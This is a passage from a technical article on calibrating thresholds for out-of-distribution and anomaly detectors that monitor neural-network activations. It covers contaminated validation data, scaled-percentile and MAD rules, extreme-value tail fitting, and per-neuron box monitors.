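With a target of 1%, the threshold is the 991st score, which belongs to the lowest of the ten contaminants. The detector then flags no normal inputs and misses any OOD input that scores below the contaminants. If all ten score around 30, the threshold is near 30 when it should have been near 4.8. The lemma's bound is 0.1% here instead of zero because it counts the contaminant exactly at the threshold as lying below it. The plain 99th percentile is one place lower, at the highest normal score, which averages 7.5. When the contaminated share is close to the target rate, moving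 the threshold by one place can therefore determine whether the detector works.

### When contaminants score low

Contaminants can also lower the threshold. For example, blank images that hardly activate the network might score below nearly all normal inputs. The bracket in the lemma then turns negative, and the false-alarm rate can rise above the target. With 990 normal inputs and ten contaminants that score below all of them, a nominal 2% false-alarm rate becomes 20/991, or 2.02%.

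According to *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), the average false alarm rate cannot exceed α/(1 − δ), whatever the contaminants look like. With a 2% target (α) and 1% of the data contaminated (δ), the rate can rise to 2.02% at most, so the example above is the worst case.

Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, simulated severe low-scoring contamination in a regression problem, where a high score means a poor prediction. One calibration point in five came from a distant cluster that lay almost exactly on the true regression line and so received low scores. With a target of 10%, the threshold rejected 12.9% of clean points. This is above the theoretical maximum of 12.5%, but the difference is within the simulation's margin of error. The contamination raised false alarms by less than a third, whereas high-scoring contaminants can disable a 99th percentile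 threshold when they make up only 1% of the data.

### Leaving the data alone, deleting scores, or labeling them

Bashari and colleagues tested the practical options on nine datasets. Three are tabular: space shuttle data, credit card transactions and network connections. The other six use CIFAR-10 photographs as normal inputs and draw the outliers from another image collection, such as SVHN or Texture, a set of photographs of surfaces. They scored the images with ReAct on a ResNet-18 network and the tabular data with Isolation Forest, which measures how few random splits separate an input from the rest of the data. In the main experiments, they contaminated up to 5% of both the training and the calibration data and averaged the results over 100 random data splits.

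The simplest option is to compute the threshold from the contaminated data unchanged. Naive-Trim first deletes the m highest scores without looking at the inputs. In the experiments, m was the true number of contaminants, which a developer would have to guess. In Label-Trim, people label the inputs with the m highest scores (50 in the experiments) and delete only the contaminants. For comparison, Bashari and colleagues also computed the threshold after removing every contaminant, which is impossible in practice.

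The table shows results for Texture with a target false alarm rate of 1%. Each cell gives the false alarm rate, then the detection rate.

| Treatment of the calibration data | 1% contaminated | 3% contaminated | 5% contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 0.8% / 19.4% | 0.6% / 15.9% | 0.4% / 12.3% |
| Naive-Trim | 1.7% / 33.4% | 2.8% / 42.4% | 3.7% / 49.3% |
| Label-Trim | 1.0% / 22.8% | 1.0% / 23.0% | 0.9% / 21.3% |
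| Every contaminant removed | 1.0% / 22.8% | 1.0% / 23.1% | 0.9% / 22.4% |

Calibrating on the contaminated data without cleaning it had the effect the lemma predicts. At 5% contamination, the detector raised fewer than half the intended false alarms and caught 12.3% of the OOD images instead of 22.4%. The loss was larger with SVHN, where detection fell from 30% with clean calibration data to 13.7%. Label-Trim recovered most of the difference with 50 labels.

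Naive-Trim caught the most OOD images, but this doesn't make it the best method, because all four treatments use the same score and differ only in where they put the threshold. With every contaminant removed and a target false alarm rate of 3%, the detector caught 44% of the Texture images at an actual rate of 3.0%, close to Naive-Trim's 49% at 3.7%. Developers who can accept that many false alarms could choose a higher target instead of using Naive-Trim, whose false alarm rate was almost four times its 1% target.

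Contamination matters less at higher target rates. At 5% contamination, removing every contaminant multiplied detections by 1.96 for a target of 1%, by 1.67 for 2% and by 1.45 for 3%, averaged over the six image datasets. Bashari and colleagues explain that contaminants mostly distort the tail of the scores, so they have less influence on lower thresholds. They did not test the maximum rule, but it is the extreme case of this trend. Its target rate is 1/(n + 1) and its threshold is the highest validation score, so one high-scoring contaminant can set the threshold.

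The pattern held with a different image network (VGG-19), a different image score (SCALE) and two other detectors for the tabular datasets. On the tabular datasets, it also held with up to 15% contamination and with contaminants chosen because they resembled normal inputs. Label-Trim helps less when the detector is weak, because fewer contaminants are then among the top scores. It can also run out of labels, leaving the threshold too high. At 5% contamination and a target false alarm rate of 3%, its actual rate on the image datasets averaged 2.1%.

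Another way to use 50 labels is to label 50 calibration inputs chosen at random and discard everything except the normal ones. With a target of 1%, this detector flagged nothing, because the rank formula requires at least 99 clean inputs for that target. Labels are more useful for checking the highest-scoring inputs in a large contaminated set than for building a small clean one.

Bashari and colleagues also prove that Label-Trim's average false alarm rate exceeds the target by at most 1/(n₀ + 1), provided that the remaining contaminants still tend to score high and that m is no larger than α(n + 1). Under this limit on m, people label only points that score at or above the original threshold. On the shuttle data, the false alarm rate stayed within the target even with more labels than the limit allows.

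### Why blind deletion raises false alarms

Naive-Trim exceeded the target even though it deleted the right number of scores. The highest scores come from both contaminants and rare normal inputs, and some contaminants score lower. Each normal input that the method deletes makes high scores seem rarer among normal inputs than they are.

If a developer deletes the top 1% of scores from clean data and then takes the 99th percentile of the rest, the threshold lies at the 98.01st percentile of the original scores (0.99 × 0.99). It flags 1.99% of new normal inputs, about twice the intended rate. For a target rate α, deleting a share d of clean data produces a false alarm rate of 1 − (1 − d)(1 − α), which is close to d + α. With a 5% deletion and a 1% target, this is almost 6%. Naive-Trim's measured false alarm rate at 5% contamination was lower, averaging 3.6%, because some of the scores it deleted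 belonged to contaminants.

Guessing m too high causes the same problem even when the detector separates the two groups perfectly. In the example with 990 normal inputs and ten contaminants, deleting the top ten scores and taking the corrected 99th percentile of the rest gives a false alarm rate of 0.9%. Deleting the top 20 instead raises the rate to 1.9%. If people labeled those 20 and deleted only the contaminants, the rate would stay at 0.9%.

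The maximum rule depends even more on keeping rare normal inputs, because a few of them determine the threshold. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) examines intrusion detectors that flag any part of a computer system scoring above the validation maximum. Keeping only a subsample of one detector's validation data raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464, though the model and its test scores had not changed. The subsampling did not single out extreme scores, and deliberately deleting the top scores lowers the maximum more directly.

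A contaminant and a rare normal input can have the same score, but they come from different sources and should be handled differently when similar inputs arrive later. Suppose one frame in 500 from a car's camera shows heavy snow, and another frame is pure static from a loose cable. If the car is meant to drive in snow and the snow frames are deleted from the validation data, each later snow frame will raise a false alarm. But the developer does want an alarm if the cable comes loose again.

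A detector can reject rare normal inputs even when they are kept in the validation data. If snow frames make up 0.2% of the data, they can all score in the top 1%, so a 99th percentile threshold may flag every one of them while the overall false alarm rate stays on target. The maximum rule would accept them, along with anything else that scores no higher. The choice is even harder when normal inputs routinely produce enormous values, as ordinary text does in some language models.

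### Filtering with different information

Deletion without labels can work if the filter uses something other than the score that sets the threshold. Wang analyzes this case and finds that the filter must remove contaminants much more often than normal inputs, and that its decisions among normal inputs should be unrelated to the score. Naive-Trim violates the second requirement as badly as possible because it filters on the score itself.

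In Wang's simulation, a filter that used only the position of the input, not the prediction error, kept 99% of clean points and fewer than one in 3,000 contaminants. The false alarm rate fell from 12.9% to 10.5%. The target was 10%, and clean calibration data gave 10.2%. In another simulation, the filter kept about 94% of both clean points and contaminants, so the contaminated share stayed at 20% and the false alarm rate at 12.5%.

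Results on real data were closer to the second result. Wang treated census records from California as normal and mixed in records from Texas, New York and Florida. Three common outlier filters removed about 5% of each group, and the false alarm rate changed by no more than 0.05 percentage points. The contamination had done little harm, so filtering could not have helped much. But the experiment shows that a standard outlier filter may be unable to tell the groups apart. File checksums, sensor logs and records of where an input came from are promising filters for activation thresholds because they don't depend on how the network responds to the input.

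### Checks before fixing a threshold

These results suggest inspecting the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ validation inputs with the highest scores when setting a percentile threshold. For a 1% target and 1,000 validation inputs, that is only ten inputs. These inputs determine whether contaminants have captured the threshold, and inspecting them stays within the limit in Label-Trim's guarantee. The next step is to delete only those whose content or origin shows that they don't belong, and to recompute the percentile from the remaining scores. If most of the inspected inputs are contaminants, there are probably more among the lower scores, so it is worth inspecting further.

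For the maximum, a practitioner can check validation inputs from the highest score downward, deleting contaminants until a confirmed normal input appears. That input's score is the threshold. The remaining inputs need no checking, because contaminants with lower scores cannot affect the maximum. If the labels are correct, the threshold is exactly the maximum score of the normal inputs, and the average false alarm rate is 1/(n₀ + 1).

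Bashari and colleagues advise treating inputs that remain doubtful as normal, which they call conservative because it keeps false alarms under control. In a safety monitor, the same choice can raise the threshold and let more OOD inputs through. It is better to report the threshold both with and without the doubtful inputs. In the earlier example, the score of 30 greatly changes the maximum but barely changes the 99th percentile. Whether to include the doubtful inputs matters only if the two thresholds are far apart. In that case, one doubtful input determines which OOD inputs the detector can catch, and readers of the results should know this.

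A wide gap between the maximum and the 99th percentile is a reason to inspect the validation data, but it is not evidence of contamination. For 1,000 clean scores from an exponential distribution, the maximum is typically about 1.6 times the 99th percentile, and clean scores from distributions with heavier tails produce much larger ratios.

Counting alarms on a second batch of data won't reveal the problem if that batch comes from the same source. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024) explains that the usual guarantee still holds for new inputs from the contaminated mixture, but not for clean ones. In the example with a 2% target and 1% contamination, the detector would flag about 2% of the second batch, as intended, but half of those alarms would be contaminants and the false alarm rate among normal inputs would be only 1%. The developer has to inspect the flagged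 inputs to find this out.

A batch of inputs that people have checked by hand gives a direct measurement of the false alarm rate. Wang recommends an independent clean sample for this purpose, because without further assumptions contaminated data alone cannot show how a threshold treats clean inputs. With the sample sizes from the previous section, the batch can show whether the rate is low enough. A threshold that contaminants have pushed far too high will pass this test easily, so it is also necessary to check that the rate is not far below the target. At a true rate of 1%, 1,000 checked inputs would produce about ten alarms, and the chance of seeing none is roughly 1 in 23,000.

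## Calculating a safety margin: what multiplying a percentile does

Even with clean validation data, developers often want some room between the threshold and the normal scores just below it. Multiplying the percentile by a factor above 1 provides that room by raising the threshold, so the detector produces fewer false alarms but accepts more OOD inputs. Whether this makes a system safer depends on which error does more harm. In the earlier example with exponential scores, a factor of 1.5 cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, but it also let through every OOD input scoring between 4.6 and 6.9. A factor of 0.8 lowers the threshold to 3.7, which catches more OOD inputs but raises the false alarm rate to 2.5%.

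A factor above 1 may be the cautious choice if needless alarms stop a production line, but the cautious factor is below 1 if the monitor is the last check before a robot arm moves. There is little reason to use a factor below 1, because a lower percentile has the same effect and a known false alarm rate. In the example, 0.8 times the 99th percentile is the 97.5th percentile. A factor above 1 is harder to replace, since it can put the threshold above the largest validation score, which no percentile can exceed. The developer then has no data at the threshold and has to rely on an assumption about the tail.

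### One factor, very different false alarm rates

If scores are exponentially distributed, the share above a threshold x is $e^{-x}$. Multiplying the threshold by k raises that share to the power k, so a factor of 1.5 turns 1% into 0.1%. In a power law with exponent 2, the share above x falls more slowly, as $1/x^2$. Multiplying the threshold by k divides the share by $k^2$, so a factor of 1.5 leaves 1%/2.25, or 0.44%. The tail of a bell curve centered on zero thins out faster than either.

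| Distribution of normal scores | 99th percentile | 1.5 × 99th percentile | False alarm rate | Factor needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 2.33 | 3.49 | 0.024% | 1.33 |
| Exponential (mean 1) | 4.61 | 6.91 | 0.10% | 1.50 |
| Power law (exponent 2, starting at 1) | 10 | 15 | 0.44% | 3.16 |

On a million normal inputs a day, the same factor produces about 240, 1,000 or 4,400 false alarms, depending on the distribution. All three distributions have exactly 1% of scores above the 99th percentile, so a developer can't tell from the percentile alone which row applies.

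Heavy tails are a practical concern for hidden activations. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) describes a detector for malicious instructions hidden in text that a language model reads. The detector projects the model's hidden states onto a chosen direction. The paper calls a fixed margin "hazardous" because the projections of harmless text are heavy-tailed, and it uses a quantile of those projections instead.

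Bounded scores cause the opposite problem. If a score cannot exceed 1 and its 99th percentile is 0.8, a threshold of 1.5 times the percentile is 1.2, so the detector never raises an alarm.

### When zero is in the wrong place

Multiplying a percentile scales its distance from zero, and for many activations zero has no special meaning. Suppose normal values along a direction in a hidden layer follow a bell curve with a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 1. The 99th percentile is −7.7, and multiplying it by 1.5 lowers the threshold to −11.5, so the detector would flag 93% of normal inputs. If the mean is 100 instead, the percentile is 102.3 and the scaled threshold is 153.5, more than 50 standard deviations above the mean. The network can behave identically in both cases, because adding a constant to a unit and subtracting it in the next layer leaves the output unchanged.

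The effect of a factor also depends on the scale of the score. Squaring a distance keeps inputs in the same order, so the maximum and percentile rules flag the same inputs either way. But multiplying a threshold on the squared distance by 1.5 is equivalent to multiplying the threshold on the distance by only about 1.22. Anyone who reports a factor therefore needs to say which score it multiplies.

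The usual repair is to measure from the median m of the validation scores and to use a measure of spread as the unit. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is a robust choice. It is the median of the distances |s − m|, so half the scores lie within one MAD of m. The threshold becomes

$$t = m + c \cdot \mathrm{MAD}$$

Adding a constant to every score now raises the threshold by the same constant, so the flagged inputs stay the same. Contaminants can move m or the MAD without limit only if they make up half the data, compared with 1% for the 99th percentile.

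A threshold based on the median and the MAD is robust, but its false alarm rate depends even more on the distribution's shape than that of a scaled percentile. The median and the MAD describe the middle of the data and contain almost no information about the tail.

| Rule | Bell curve | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 99th percentile | 0.024% | 0.10% | 0.44% |
| 99th percentile + 1 MAD | 0.13% | 0.62% | 0.94% |
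| Median + 5 MAD | 0.04% | 4.5% | 11% |

A developer who chose "median plus 5 MAD" on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve would get about 300 times as many false alarms as expected if they followed the power law instead. The rule in the middle row comes from *TMT* (2026), which monitors the internal representations of robot-control models for signs that a hidden trigger has taken over. In that rule, the percentile mostly determines the threshold, and the MAD adds a small margin that hardly reduces false alarms when the tail is heavy.

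Rules based on the mean and standard deviation have the same weakness. *SLAM* (2026), a method for watermarking text from language models, standardizes a score built from activations and flags text at two standard deviations or more. It gives the false alarm rate as about 2.3%, which is right for a bell curve, but the rate would be 5% if the scores were exponential. The gap widens at higher cutoffs. *BitFlipScope* (2025) searches a language model for layers damaged by flipped memory bits and derives its cutoff by assuming tails as thin as a bell curve's. For 100 layers and a 1% chance of any false alarm, its formula gives 4.3, but in practice it uses cutoffs between 6 and 8. A cutoff of 6 would almost never produce a false alarm if the tails were that thin, but with exponential tails, up to 9% of checks on a healthy model could produce one.

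It is safer to use the MAD to put scores on a common scale and a percentile to set the threshold. *ContraLog* (2026), which detects anomalies in computer log files, centers four scores on their medians, divides each by its MAD, combines them into one number and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of that number. It also adds a small constant to the MAD to avoid dividing by zero. A MAD of zero is also a problem for hidden units whose activation is zero on most inputs. Their median is zero too, so a threshold of "median plus 5 MAD" would flag every input that activates them at all.

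Another option is to reshape the scores first. *COMBOOD* (2026) takes the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer of an image classifier, transforms them to make their distribution more symmetric, and then standardizes them. Symmetry makes a margin measured in standard deviations more reasonable, though it doesn't guarantee thin tails.

### Fitting the tail instead of guessing a factor

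If the right factor depends on the tail, it makes sense to estimate the tail. Extreme value theory does this for wave heights, for example, so that engineers can design dikes the sea will almost never top. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that uses the theory to set alarm thresholds.

The method is called peaks over threshold. It starts from a high but not extreme percentile u, such as the 98th, and looks only at the excesses, meaning how far each higher score lies above u. For a very wide range of distributions, the excesses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution if u is high enough:

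$$P(s - u > y \mid s > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess. The shape ξ describes how the tail thins out, and is positive for power laws, zero for exponential tails and negative for scores with an upper limit. Siffer and colleagues estimate both by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed excesses most probable.

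The threshold follows from a short calculation. If $N_u$ of n validation scores lie above u, the chance that a new normal score exceeds t is about $N_u/n$ times the probability above, with y = t − u. Setting this equal to the target false alarm rate α and solving for t gives

$$t = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{N_u}{\alpha n}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right]$$

When ξ is zero, this becomes $t = u + \sigma \ln(N_u/(\alpha n))$.

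Suppose 1,000 validation scores have a 98th percentile of 4.0, and the fit to the 20 scores above it gives σ = 1.0 and ξ = 0.1. For a target of 0.1%, $N_u/(\alpha n)$ is 20, and the threshold is 4 + 10 × (20^0.1 − 1), or 7.5. For a target of 0.01%, the ratio is 200 and the threshold is 11.0. This second target is a tenth of the lowest average false alarm rate that the maximum of 1,000 scores can provide. A scaled percentile can also set a threshold this high, but only the tail fit estimates the false alarm rate to expect.

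Fitting the tail can also give a more stable threshold than taking the maximum when both correspond to a rate of 0.1%. If the fitted tail is correct, its threshold has a standard error of about 1.0, while the maximum of 1,000 such scores has a standard deviation of roughly 2. The fitted threshold varies less because it uses 20 scores instead of one.

Siffer and colleagues tested the algorithm on 15,000 values from a bell curve with a target of 0.1%, for which the true threshold is 3.09. They repeated the test 100 times for each of several starting batch sizes, from 300 to 5,000 values. The average error shrank as more values arrived and ended at about the same level regardless of the starting batch size. This version keeps refitting on new data, so a developer who fits once on 1,000 scores shouldn't expect the accuracy it reached by the end of the test.

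*Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) computes a threshold of this kind and then multiplies it by a further factor. This brings back the original problem, because the target rate no longer applies to the threshold in use.

### Tail fits on network activations

Researchers have begun to apply extreme value theory to hidden activations, with modest results so far. In *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025) measured how far an image's activations lie from those of the training images in each class, and fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the large distances. On ImageNet, their detector's AUROC was 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points lower than that of a plain-distance detector for four of five OOD datasets. On CIFAR-100, their detector held up much better than the plain-distance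 one when fitted on a small part of the training data.

These results are little evidence about thresholds, however, because AUROC doesn't depend on one. Within a class, the fitted probability rises with distance, so the two detectors rank its inputs the same way. They can differ only in how they compare distances across classes.

In *EAGLE*, Peng, Huang and Choi (2026) compared two thresholds for detecting defects in photographs of industrial products, using features from the image network WideResNet-50. Each image's score is the distance of its most unusual patch from a store of normal patches. Because this score is a maximum over many patches, they fitted the generalized extreme value distribution, the counterpart of the generalized Pareto for maxima, and set one threshold at its 98th percentile. The other threshold was the mean plus three standard deviations. The full system passes the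 detector's decision to a language model that can read images. The tail fit gave no measurable improvement in this system's balanced accuracy, which was 92.9% with the tail fit and 93.1% with the simpler rule on one benchmark, and 87.8% against 88.3% on another.

Both rules rely on the normal images seen in use being similar to those used for the fit. On MVTec-LOCO, a benchmark of logical defects such as missing or misplaced parts, balanced accuracy fell to about 51%, close to guessing. In three of its five product categories, the detector flagged every image, including the normal ones. Peng and colleagues attribute the failure to scores that don't fit the extreme value assumption. But those thresholds came from the mean and standard deviation, so the tail fit can't be the whole explanation. They also set thresholds on the same training images that supplied the store of normal patches, which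 may have made the thresholds too low.

### Where the fit goes wrong

The worked example uses only 20 excesses. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives the standard error of the shape as about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{N_u}$, or 0.25 in the example, so the data can barely distinguish an upper limit from a heavy tail. The effect is limited at the 0.1% target, where one standard error in either direction moves the threshold by 1.0 and the actual false alarm rate lies between about 0.05% and 0.2%. At 0.01%, the threshold lies further beyond the data and depends more on the poorly known shape. Its standard error is about 3.8, and the actual rate can be anywhere from 0.001% to 0.12%.

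Zhou's experiments show that a bad fit can look convincing. They concern the toxicity of text from language models rather than activations, but the fitting procedure is the same. With 2,000 prompts and 100 excesses, adding noise to a model's input appeared to raise the shape from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the two values were 0.907 and 0.916. A standard goodness-of-fit test did not detect the problem in the small experiment. Zhou requires at least 500 excesses before comparing shapes, which means at least 25,000 validation inputs if the fit starts at the 98th percentile.

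*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) accepts 30 excesses above the 98th percentile as enough, which requires 1,500 scores. But its target is 1%, and 15 of those scores would already lie above the 99th percentile, so a plain percentile could work nearly as well without a fitted curve.

The starting percentile must be high enough to exclude ordinary scores, which the Pareto curve doesn't describe, but low enough to leave enough excesses for the fit. Siffer and colleagues use the 98th percentile and say that the exact choice matters little as long as it is high and lies below the final threshold. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) suggests that the top 1% is often reasonable. Zhou found that the choice mattered more. As the starting point moved from the 70th percentile to the 98.5th,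 the fitted shape fluctuated with a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.19, depending on the model. Of the five starting points compared, one pair of language models seemed to have different tails only at the 97th percentile. A sensible precaution is to refit from several starting points and see whether the threshold moves. *A Statistical-AI Framework for Detecting Transient Flares in SDSS Stripe 82* (2026) did this for quasar brightness, with starting points from the 90th to the 98th percentile, and found a stable boundary.

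Extrapolating a threshold needs extra care when scores have an upper limit. Zhou's toxicity scores were probabilities, and many were just below 1. Fits at the 95th percentile gave shape parameters of about 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean extremely heavy tails. A threshold extrapolated from these fits could lie above 1, which no score can reach. After a logit transformation, log(s/(1 − s)), which removes the limit, the shape parameters at the 99th percentile were close to zero or slightly negative.

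Contaminants are the most serious problem for this method because it fits only the highest scores, where contaminants are most likely to be. If one of the 1,000 exponential scores in the earlier example is replaced with 30, the 20 excesses above the 98th percentile include one of about 26. A maximum-likelihood fit to that excess and 19 typical ones gives a shape of about 0.54 instead of zero. The threshold for a 0.1% target rises from 6.9 to about 10.5, and the threshold for a 0.01% target rises from 9.2 to about 30, as high as the contaminant itself. The 99th percentile moved by only 0.1 in the same situation. Inspecting high-scoring inputs is therefore at least as important for a tail fit as for the percentile rule.

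A fit test may catch heavy contamination. *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* (2026), which uses tail fits to decide how many search results to pass to a language model, notes that a second population in the tail worsens the fit. But one contaminant among 20 excesses can look like a heavy tail. The quasar study, for example, interprets a positive shape as consistent with the flares it is looking for, so the abnormal events are part of the tail that sets the boundary. It flagged 92 of 9,104 quasars, almost exactly the 1% that the boundary allows for false alarms, so the count alone is not evidence that any of them are real flares.

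### Checking a factor on a second held-out set

In *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026) call a threshold from a tail fit "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee". The same is true of a scaled percentile. They recommend testing the threshold once on untouched data and reporting the false alarm rate with an uncertainty interval.

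A developer can check a scaled percentile by computing the percentile on one part of the validation data, fixing the factor, and counting false alarms on the rest. With 5,000 fresh in-distribution inputs and a factor of 1.5 on the 99th percentile, the expected count is about one if activations follow a bell curve, five if they follow an exponential distribution, and 22 if they follow the power law. If the count is 22, the 95% interval for the true false-alarm rate is 0.28% to 0.67%, which rules out the 0.1% the developer may have hoped for. If the count is five, the interval is 0.03% to 0.23%.

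The second set can check only one factor, because a developer who tries several until the results look good has used that set to choose the threshold. The smallest factor that produces no alarms puts the threshold at the maximum of the second set. A developer can also aim for a 0.1% alarm rate by dividing each of the 5,000 fresh scores by the percentile and using the fifth-highest ratio as the factor. This has the usual rank guarantee, but the resulting threshold is the fifth-highest score in the second set. Tuning a factor on normal data therefore amounts to choosing another percentile. A factor adds something new only when it puts the threshold beyond the range of the data. The check is weak there, because no alarms in 5,000 inputs shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 0.06%.

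Some developers have too little data to split. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 200 clean examples. It leaves out one example at a time, refits the detector's statistics on the other 199 and scores the one left out. This avoids the bias of scoring examples with statistics fitted to them. The threshold is the 90th percentile of these scores, which can reasonably be estimated from 200 examples. Developers can also use the scores to roughly check a scaling factor, but not for false-positive rates far below 1%.

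The second set should also cover the range of inputs that the detector will receive in use. *TMT* fitted its detector on harmless runs of three robot tasks and tested it on other tasks. Its first threshold is the 99th percentile of the highest scores from each held-out run, plus a margin, and a second score can also raise an alarm. Against three kinds of attack, *TMT* detected 100%, 83.4% and 73.6% of triggered runs, and it flagged 0.6%, 8.6% and 0% of harmless ones. The 8.6% is far higher than a threshold above the 99th percentile would suggest. Unfamiliar tasks are a likely reason, and new runs of the original three tasks might not have revealed the problem.

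## Experiments with monitors that bound each neuron's range

Researchers have used unfamiliar images and questions to test monitors that apply the maximum rule, and a matching minimum rule, to each neuron separately. Engineers use the same kind of range to contain hardware faults, in which a flipped bit rather than an unusual input causes the extreme value.

### The box monitor

Henzinger and colleagues build their monitor after training the network. They run the training data through the network again, keep the images that it classifies correctly, and record the activations in the watched layer for each class. They then use k-means clustering to group similar activations within each class. For each cluster, the monitor stores every neuron's minimum and maximum activation. Together these intervals form a box with one dimension per neuron.

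In their two-neuron example, five training inputs of one class give an interval of 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. The network predicts the class of each new input, and the monitor checks only the boxes for that class. An input is outside a box if any neuron's activation is outside its interval, and the monitor issues a warning if the input is outside every box for its predicted class. If the network predicts the class in the example, the monitor accepts activations of 0.03 and 0.35 but rejects 0.03 and 0.41.

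Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (43 kinds of German traffic signs). They trained each network on some of the classes and tested it on images from all of them, so the classes left out served as novelties. They counted a warning as correct whenever the network's prediction was wrong, which included misclassified images of known classes.

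The experiments compared the monitor with a detector that rejects an image when the network's confidence is below 0.9 or 0.99. That detector did poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes, because the network was often almost fully confident about novel images too. Monitoring more layers produced more warnings, most of them correct. On MNIST with few known classes, several layers together detected novel images that no single layer did. Checking 10,000 MNIST images in four layers took about two seconds on a laptop.

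Another version of the experiment added the test images of the known classes to the data that define the boxes. This removed all false warnings, but only because a box monitor never rejects an input that helped to define its boxes. Although the boxes had grown to cover thousands of additional normal images, in many cases the monitor caught almost as many novelties as before, so most of those novelties must have been outside the wider boxes too.

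### Clustering and enlargement

A single box around a whole class can contain a lot of empty space, and the monitor accepts any novel input that falls there. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) illustrate this with five points in two dimensions in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*. One box around all five has an area of 0.72, while splitting the points into two clusters gives two boxes with a total area of 0.09. They also build boxes from inputs that the network misclassified. If a new input falls into both kinds of box, their monitor marks it as uncertain.

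Henzinger and colleagues found that clustering could improve precision substantially. Their algorithm adds clusters until another one would improve the fit by less than a chosen fraction. But each added cluster leaves fewer images to define each box, and a range taken from a small sample is too narrow. This was a problem on GTSRB, which has fewer than 1,000 training images per class in their experiments. Each box has 168 limits, two for each of the 84 neurons in the network's last hidden layer. Even with a single box set from 1,000 held-out images, by the rank argument, up to 168/1,001, or 17%, of new normal images can fall outside. Henzinger and colleagues used coarser clustering for this dataset and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

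Enlarging a box from its center adds a margin that, unlike the scaled percentile's, doesn't depend on where zero is. But the margin is proportional to the range between the neuron's lowest and highest values, so a single extreme value can inflate it. If the range is 0 to 5, a 10% enlargement moves the upper limit to 5.25. If a contaminant has stretched the range to 0 to 30, the same enlargement moves the limit to 31.5.

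Henzinger and colleagues chose the enlargement on MNIST by calculating how much the boxes would have to grow to contain each test image. With five known and five novel classes, an enlargement of 9% eliminated the false warnings. That figure comes from the test images, so new images could still cause false warnings at 9%. The required enlargement is a single score per image, so a developer could instead compute it for validation images and apply the percentile rule to those scores.

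An earlier monitor shows how much such widening can reduce detection. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) recorded only which neurons were on or off for each training image, and flagged new images whose pattern had not been recorded. They then widened the accepted set by allowing a few neurons to differ from a recorded pattern. On MNIST, allowing two differences cut the share of validation images flagged from 7.66% to 0.6% and raised the share of flagged images that were misclassified from 10.7% to 31.7%.

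The widened monitor also caught fewer of the network's errors. The network misclassified 1.19% of the images, and the original monitor flagged about 69% of these, compared with about 16% for the widened one. A monitor for stop signs in GTSRB kept most of its warnings about errors when it was widened. Allowing three differences reduced warnings from 32.92% of images to 4.58%, while warnings about misclassified images fell only from 3.3% to 2.5% of all images. These were errors on normal images, and real novelties may behave differently.

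### Why new data can only widen a box

New values can widen a neuron's range but never narrow it. As Wu and colleagues point out, the box for part of a dataset therefore always lies inside the box for the whole. If the clusters stay fixed, a monitor accepts at least as many inputs after data is added. Rerunning the clustering can change this, because it can split an old cluster and leave out space that the previous box contained.

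Henzinger and colleagues treat this growth as a form of learning. They take a false warning as a sign that the monitor needs more training data, and they consider every warning genuine once no normal input can enlarge the boxes any further. The boxes can reach that point if activations have hard limits that the data can reach, but not if activations are exponentially distributed. In that case, the average maximum is 7.5 for 1,000 values, 9.8 for 10,000 and 12.1 for 100,000, and it keeps rising by 2.3 with each tenfold increase.

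Adding clean data also cannot correct a maximum that is too high, because new inputs can only raise it or leave it unchanged. In the earlier example, one contaminant among 1,000 inputs raised the maximum to 30 and the 99th percentile by about 0.1. If the developer then adds 9,000 clean inputs, the percentile's error shrinks to about 0.01, but the maximum stays at 30 until someone removes the contaminant.

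Box monitors are partly protected against this because Henzinger and colleagues leave misclassified training images out when they build the boxes. Their experiments suggested that this reduced the number of missed novelties. Filtering by classification result is safer than deleting the highest values because it doesn't rely on the activation range itself, but it cannot remove a corrupted image that the network still classifies correctly.

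### Later monitors

Enlarging every box by the same percentage does not account for some neurons reacting more strongly than others to small changes in the input. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) calculates a separate margin for each neuron. For every training input, the method computes the lowest and highest values each neuron could take if the input, or an earlier layer, changed by up to a set amount. The box covers all of these values, so an input within that distance of a training example never triggers a warning.

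Cheng tested this on a network that steers a vehicle around a laboratory race track. The best ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of inputs, and the new margins cut this to 0.125%. The detection rate for darkness, a construction site and ice on the track stayed about the same. At ten frames a second, false alarms would fall from nearly four a minute to one every 80 seconds, which would still be too many for most drivers. Cheng also found monitors that raised no false alarms but hardly ever gave a warning in abnormal scenes.

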